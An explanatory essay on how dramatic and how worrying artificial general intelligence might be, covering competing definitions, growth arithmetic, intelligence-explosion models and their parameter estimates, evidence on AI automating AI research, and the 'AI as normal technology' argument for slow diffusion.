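# How dramatic would artificial general intelligence be, and how worried should we be about it?

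## What does it mean to call AGI dramatic or near-fantastical?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build one within the next decade. Opinions differ unusually widely about what would follow. Some researchers expect a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. Others expect machines to take over scientific research, the economy to double every few years, and people perhaps to lose control of what happens next.

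Those who hold the second view often admit that it sounds odd. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, argues in *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI could bring a "radically unfamiliar" future within this century, but he concedes that the thesis has "a wacky, sci-fi feel". Genewein and colleagues say much the same of forecasts that extend the trends of the past decade, and the reason is clear from their arithmetic. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on computing hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning the amount of computation available once better algorithms count as extra hardware. Over ten years, that is a factor of ten billion, so for every copy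 of an AI system that runs today, there could then be more copies than there are people on Earth.

The multiplication is simple, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that all three trends last ten years. Genewein and colleagues also say that even AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that it might never achieve some of the wilder things often predicted, such as curing ageing or uploading a human brain. "Near-fantastical" therefore describes how a claim sounds to people used to ordinary change, not whether it is true.

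### Four names for advanced AI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any kind of operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and notes that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify what counts as "most".

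The term "AGI" also leaves open which humans the machine has to match, so it is too vague for arguments that depend on the level of ability. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme defines levels by percentile. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody.

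High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, sets a higher bar. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used HLMI to mean a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is much easier to achieve. It therefore matters which definition a forecaster is using. Here, HLMI has the meaning given by Grace and colleagues.

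Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. DeepMind's AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner.

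"Transformative AI" is a different kind of term, because it is defined by AI's effects on the world rather than its abilities. Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) uses it more broadly, for AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) apply it to AI with an impact on the scale of electricity's and keep "radically transformative AI" for Karnofsky's sense. Here, "transformative AI" has Karnofsky's meaning.

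The same system could meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose a system writes software, drafts contracts, keeps accounts and handles customers better and more cheaply than skilled people do, but cannot wire a house and is poor at learning a new job from experience. If desk work makes up most of what the economy pays for, the system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. It is not HLMI, because HLMI must be able to do every task, including wiring a house. It also falls short on the measure that Burnell and colleagues propose, which compares a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and learning, and treats a score below the human median on any of them as a significant weakness. Whether it is transformative AI depends on how people use it, and it would not be if regulators kept it in the laboratory. Conversely, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone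 stress that a collection of separate, specialised programs could together perform most economically relevant tasks and transform society, even if none of them were anything like a general intelligence.

The wording of the question makes a very large difference to the answers. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A separate group in the same survey, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they differ so much. One of their guesses is that some respondents were thinking of adoption, despite being told not to. That mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues, whose report devotes a chapter to definitions, also describe the 2116 estimate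 as requiring economic deployment.

### Three sizes of change

We can roughly gauge the size of AGI's effects by comparing them with past changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start with change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then ask how broad the change is (how many parts of life it affects) and how extreme (how much it alters each of them).

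Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use electricity as their model of a broad change. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology, meaning one that starts with much room for improvement, spreads to many uses and sets off further inventions. Although electricity altered almost every part of daily life, they rank the Industrial Revolution above it, because measures of health, wealth and energy use changed course around that period in a way that no single later invention has matched. Sustained economic growth also dates from then. They could find no single technology that clearly produced a change this large on its own, and they suspect that clusters of technologies did it together. They think AI might still bring about such a change, because it is less a single invention than a method that produces many.

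An even more dramatic possibility is change with no precedent. Karnofsky means something like this when he writes of a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. Genewein and colleagues describe a more sober version, in which AGI sets off a series of transformations across science and technology, whereas the Industrial Revolution was a single transformation.

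If output grows at a constant rate *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 30% a year, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or about 2.6 years. The table applies the formula to four rates from the debate. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected the lower two from a panel of economists and other forecasters of the US economy. They also report the 18% rate, which comes from the economist Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI. The 30% rate is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the forecast that the world could reach it by 2030 to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner.

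| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 times | Median forecast in Karger and colleagues |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 times | Economists' median in Karger and colleagues, if AI progress is rapid |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 63 times | Korinek's model |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times | Threshold for explosive growth |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a short account of the same study, puts the US economy of 2050 at $54.7 trillion with 3.5% annual growth and $43.7 trillion with 2.5%, a difference of a quarter. Growth at the higher rate would still be familiar, since the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 700 times its present size after 25 years, and nobody knows what such an economy would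 contain. Some of the institute's respondents doubted that GDP would still mean much in a world changed that radically.

On this scale, a second Industrial Revolution is hard to distinguish from something unprecedented. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often translate "transformative AI" into a tenfold acceleration of growth. Growth of 2.5% a year would become 25%, and the economy would double about every three years. A shift modelled on the Industrial Revolution would therefore produce unprecedented growth, because it would start from an economy that already grows quickly.

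An AI system's abilities also don't determine how much it would change the economy. Economists expect the 3.5% growth shown in the table if, by 2030, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or even days. Such AI would be close to HLMI in ability, yet on this forecast growth would resemble that of the 1990s. Korinek's model assumes machines of a broadly similar kind and arrives at 18%. At least one of these estimates is badly wrong, but the disagreement is at least as much about economies as about AI.

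### Four questions inside one word

People use "dramatic" to describe how large a change AGI would bring, how fast it would come, whether it would be good or bad, and how likely it is. An argument that settles one of these questions can easily seem to settle the others.

Speed can refer to when a capable system first exists or to how long the world then takes to change. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability from its deployment, and both from the transformation of society. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains came two to four decades after adoption. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. That lag may be a poor guide to software, however, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

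One can coherently believe that the change will be enormous but slow. Karnofsky reports that many people react to his thesis in roughly this way. They accept that advanced AI may remake civilisation and carry it across the galaxy, but think this is 500 or 10,000 years away. One can also believe that the change will be fast but do little harm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could have effects on the scale of electricity in much less time than electricity took, since it can run on information technology already in place. They worry about the adjustment, but someone with more faith in institutions could accept their timing and expect the adjustment to go well.

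Survey designers have learned to ask separately whether the outcome would be good or bad. The questionnaire in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Many respondents give weight to both good and bad outcomes. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Calling these respondents optimists leaves out their view that disaster is unlikely but possible.

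It also matters whether probabilities like these are conditional, because two people with the same opinion can quote different numbers if only one assumes that HLMI arrives. The 5% does assume this. If someone gives a 5% chance of disaster should HLMI arrive this century, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by then, they put the chance that HLMI arrives this century and ends in disaster at 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

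### What trepidation means

Trepidation is, first, a feeling of unease about something that has not happened and might not. Karnofsky, for example, says that neither excitement nor fear quite describes his own state, and reports "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". Philosophers ask whether such a feeling is fitting, meaning whether the fear is in proportion to the actual danger.

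Trepidation is also a readiness to give something up, mainly attention, money or time. Time counts because a society that delays a powerful technology also delays its benefits to people who may need them. People can be ready to make such sacrifices without feeling anxious. Sarma and colleagues point out that a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 requires thorough planning even if planners think it improbable. A defence planner can do that work calmly, while someone else may lie awake over AI and change nothing. Karnofsky issues a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action. He asks people to take the steps that look good on almost any view, and otherwise to get into a position to act well later.

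We can then ask whether the dramatic description of AGI is accurate, in both size and speed, and how much concern is warranted, both as a feeling and as a willingness to pay. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. An enormous change might be a good one, and nuclear weapons gave people excellent reason to be afraid even though they did little to transform everyday economic life.

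## Why might AGI change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did?

The machines of the Industrial Revolution took over much physical work, but people still had to invent the next machine. New ideas come from a limited number of researchers, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train another. If AGI could do research, the supply of researchers would depend on how many computers there are and how efficiently the software runs on them. Most arguments that AGI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did start from this difference.

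### Copying researchers

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines the Duplicator, a machine that instantly copies any person. A laboratory that owned one could have a thousand copies of its best scientist. Karnofsky argues from the theory of economic growth that the world economy would then grow explosively. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output can feed more people, so growth keeps accelerating. This loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they became richer, and growth in the richest countries has since been fairly steady. The Duplicator would restore the loop, because wealth could again produce more people. A sufficiently capable AI system would do the same for research, since anyone who can pay for the computing can run another copy.

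In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of how many copies of an AI researcher there might be. The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a person's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading AI companies now employ thousands.

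This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If it cost a thousand times more, there would be 20,000 AI researchers instead of 20 million, which is still a large laboratory but not a new kind of civilisation. But running costs fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many copies after a little over three years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

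### Good's argument and the gap in it

The extra researchers could also work on AI itself. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than its makers were. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

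Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, which designs one 5 points better, which designs one 2.5 points better, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show that progress need not speed up even if AI does all AI research. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something that AI cannot supply.

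People also use the term "intelligence explosion" for several outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which happens in some equations but couldn't happen physically. Chan and colleagues use it for an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Their definition is close to the sense used here and is more useful to test.

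### When does the loop speed up?

In a simple model, suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and let efficiency be the amount of research those computers can do in a given time. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

To double efficiency, researchers then have to multiply total research by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, because ideas get harder to find. But the workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last.

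If *r* is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 0.79 times as long. The table shows three values of *r*. The first doubling is set at 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing needed to train a model.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
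|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 17 days | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5.4 years | 20 years |

AI improves AI in all three rows, but only the first row is an explosion. In the last row, progress fades even though there are more AI researchers each year, all working as hard as before. So AI companies' use of AI to build AI doesn't by itself imply an explosion, which depends on whether *r* is above or below 1.

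When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time (about 22 months for *r* = 1.5), a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in real systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Efficiency has physical limits, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 for AI as well. An intelligence explosion would be a stretch of doublings before that happens, and nobody knows how many there would be. Three doublings would make AI eight times as efficient, which would be impressive but not obviously revolutionary, while twenty would make it about a million times as efficient.

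### What is *r*?

Economists write *r* as λ ÷ β. The numerator, λ (lambda), measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The denominator, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. The formula above assumes λ is 1.

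Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from a study of three subfields of AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. On these figures *r* is about 1.39, and AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Some of this speed comes from the high λ, which implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers get in each other's way at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, caps λ at 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up still takes only about 23 months, instead of 17.

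The value of *r* matters far more. Tadepalli gathers the published estimates and adds his own. The published ones come from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Speed of efficiency gains compared with growth in research inputs | Not given | 1 to 4 |
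| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models, with evidence from training | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the language-model range is entirely above 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but is far from establishing it.

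The data behind these numbers are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who have published papers in a field, which is a crude stand-in for the work done in private laboratories. Most of the studies measure how efficiently models train, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently models run. These studies also leave out much of the gain from work done after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Including it would raise *r*.

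A more serious problem is that the historical gains came while companies were also buying far more computers, and some of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on this. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt older AI systems with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining changes, which would have helped small systems just as much, contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed stock of computers, as in the model above, they might find improvements much more slowly than people did in that period.

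Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy reading, in which researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for others. A workforce with a fixed stock of computers would look for methods suited to that stock. Both readings fit the historical record, since nobody has done frontier AI research without a growing supply of computers.

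The need for experiments could also slow progress. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, so a million AI researchers sharing one data centre may spend most of their time waiting. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and better AI researchers might learn to predict more. Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest runs.

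The equations might also fail for very large workforces. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, whether from one thousand to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because more researchers only speed up research if they can divide it into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The article still treats a technological explosion as the probable result of automating research, though the usual evidence for one looks weaker.

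### Better researchers or more of them?

Any model that represents all AI progress as a single number is also flawed because it treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equations imply that enough first-year computing students would together do better AI research than he does, which seems implausible.

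Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks for a given amount of computing. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less computing, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more kinds of task, but the same number of AI workers has to cover all of them.

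Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast AI gets cheaper at a fixed standard of work (about 2.5 times a year) with how fast the research staff of AI laboratories has grown (about 2.4 times a year). The ratio of the logarithms of these rates gives an *r* of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR, an evaluation organisation, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that previously only humans could do, and he attributes a little under half of the trend to software. He calculates an *r* of 3.45 for capability.

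Capability therefore seems to be growing fast enough, while efficiency is on the borderline. To allow for error, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges in the literature. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the percentage depends on how he chose the ranges. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, the possibility that AI takes over research completely, and what might follow if AI became better than any person at choosing what to work on.

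Whether an explosion occurred depended heavily on how fast efficiency grew, and estimates of that growth range from about 1.1 to 3.2 times a year. No explosion occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Much of the argument about whether AI will transform civilisation could therefore depend on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

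### Hardware and money

All this assumes a fixed stock of computers, which is a useful simplification over months but unrealistic over years. AI can also help design better chips, and the revenue from it, if large enough, can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

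Two feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.7%, and that the same is true of hardware. On its own, each would have a falling percentage growth rate, because its speed of progress would rise by a smaller percentage than its level. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in each also raises the speed of progress in the other by 0.4%. When both improve by 1%, the speed of progress in each rises by 0.7% + 0.4%, or 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

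In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations become infinite, within six years. This shouldn't be read as a forecast of timing, but it does show that AI could automate very little research outside software and still set off explosive growth, if the links between sectors are as strong as the model assumes. The result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation proceeds fast enough. Those who expect AGI to be a more ordinary technology mainly argue that such tasks, or weak links, will hold back the whole economy.

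Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to keep progress accelerating are also the slowest. A company can use an improved model to develop the next one almost at once, but a new chip needs a factory, which takes years to build. So an acceleration slow enough for people to notice and debate may be more likely than one that happens inside a single company within months.

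AI progress does not stop if *r* turns out to be below 1. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: recursive improvement, adding more computing power, discovering a new approach to AI, and having large numbers of AI agents work together as a collective. These can proceed in parallel, but each has obstacles. For example, investment cannot multiply by 2.5 every year forever, and good training data may run out. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, even exponential growth in computing power gives only steady progress. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion could still expect superintelligence to arrive by one of the slower routes.

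### A century in a decade

An intelligence explosion would make AI better, but that alone wouldn't change how people live. For AGI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution, fast AI progress would also have to lead to fast progress in everything else.

In the best-known version of this argument, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this a "compressed 21st century". He argues that millions of AI scientists would think far faster than people, but cells would still take time to grow, clinical trials would still take time to run, and experiments would often have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore estimates a speed-up of about ten times and considers a hundred times much more doubtful.

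In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought extend the claim to technology in general, arguing that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They ask readers to imagine everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in ten years. At that speed, the Manhattan Project, which took about three years to build an atomic bomb, would have taken less than four months, and governments would have had only a few years to get from the first bomb to arms control treaties. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the number of AI researchers to grow so much faster than the number of human researchers that progress could speed up greatly even without a runaway loop of AI improving its own software.

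If AGI compresses a century of progress into a decade, the comparison with the Industrial Revolution makes sense. That revolution took generations, and people who lived through it could mostly use what they had learned as children. A person who was thirty at the start of the compressed century would be forty at the end.

But the case that AI will speed up everything else is weaker than the case that it will speed up AI research. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and a program can check within minutes whether a change made the code faster, while biologists have to wait for results from mice. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to most of the economy, and think the narrow kind more likely to accelerate soon. Progress would then probably be very uneven, with old problems in mathematics solved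 while messier fields hardly advanced. There are already signs of this pattern. Genewein and colleagues' list of what frontier AI systems have done at great expense includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts, but no new medicine that patients can take. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

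Amodei's tenfold figure already allows for some of these delays, but it is an informed guess, and no one has measured *r* for biology done by machines.

### How strong is the loop today?

The first part of the argument is easier to check, because AI companies now use AI on a large scale in their own research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead, meaning that they complete the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

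That is a remarkable change in half a year, but it needs some careful interpretation. As Tadepalli explains, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It has published only the totals, and it used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledges in its September 2026 post on the measure. The share of work automated also doesn't tell us how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any staff time and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. They surely do get help with the rest, but nobody can work out how much from the 26%.

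Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers, in a survey published with the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reported about 4 times. People are not good at judging how much AI speeds them up. A METR experiment in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily more progress.

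Cunningham and colleagues use the most generous of these survey figures to test whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate without more people or more computers, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is essentially *r*, and which they set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
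- the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, which is the unknown;
- the gain in points from better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5 for each unit on a logarithmic scale.

Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit, and the release of Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

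The conclusion is reasonable, but its margin is smaller than it looks. If the return to research were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop would already be just strong enough. But the fourfold figure is very probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only 4.4%, well below the threshold on either estimate of the return to research. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and the most recent points probably added more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues think so, and expect the loop to keep getting stronger.

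There is other evidence that AI is already useful in AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI is short of computers, so it would be unlikely to allow this if it got nothing in return. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. But AI still fails at some ordinary tasks. GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

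Chan and colleagues use the same calculation and agree that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but they stress that newer systems are probably getting close. They expect much more automation of AI research within a few years and say that people should take seriously even the possibility of full automation in that time. Their view deserves some weight because 22 researchers, with backgrounds from neural networks to moral philosophy, put their names to it. Several of them work for companies that benefit if people believe AI will soon be enormously powerful, although the researchers also call on governments to regulate those companies more closely. They describe the evidence as "preliminary and sometimes mixed".

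AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. To estimate the strength of the loop properly, economists need to know how these companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on what the companies spend on running AI workers.

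## Why might AGI turn out to be a large but ordinary technology?

Even if AI companies automate their own research and one of them builds AGI within a few years, daily life could change at roughly the pace it did with electricity. Firms and governments might need decades to learn to use AGI well, and the tasks it could not do might limit the value of the tasks it could. The companies might also fail to build AGI, because today's methods may not lead to it, let alone to superintelligence. These three arguments are independent, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

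### From invention to reorganised factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out in detail. First, researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train AI models. Companies then build products with it, and people and firms start to use them. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology, a stage that Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion. They expect this process to take decades for AI, as it did for earlier inventions of similar size.

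Electricity is one of their examples. The first central power stations opened in 1881, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). That share took about two more decades to pass 50%, and productivity did not clearly benefit until then.

In *On the Dynamo and Email*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the motion to machines packed closely together. Many owners who switched to electricity put a large electric motor where the steam engine had stood and kept everything else. Nobody had to shovel coal any more, but the work went on much as before. The better idea was to give each machine its own small motor, which seems obvious now but took decades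 to catch on.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much (cited in an IMF article, 2025).

The later stages can also slow down the earlier ones, because developers learn from what goes wrong in use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed three hours of training to become better than any human. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because engineers find many of the problems only on real roads, and the public will tolerate only so many accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work is more like driving than like chess. Much of what an AI system would need to know about a particular company, for example, is not written down.

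For the same reason, they distrust test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides from a World Bank conference, Narayanan calls this the gap between capability and reliability and lists it as one of several "speed limits". Others are the time users take to learn and the time organisations take to change.

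Even software takes time to diffuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, although ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Their September 2025 guide to their essay, published in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, says that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people a new capability overnight, but two months is too short for many of them to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they think it mostly makes AI *feel* faster, because people have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it.

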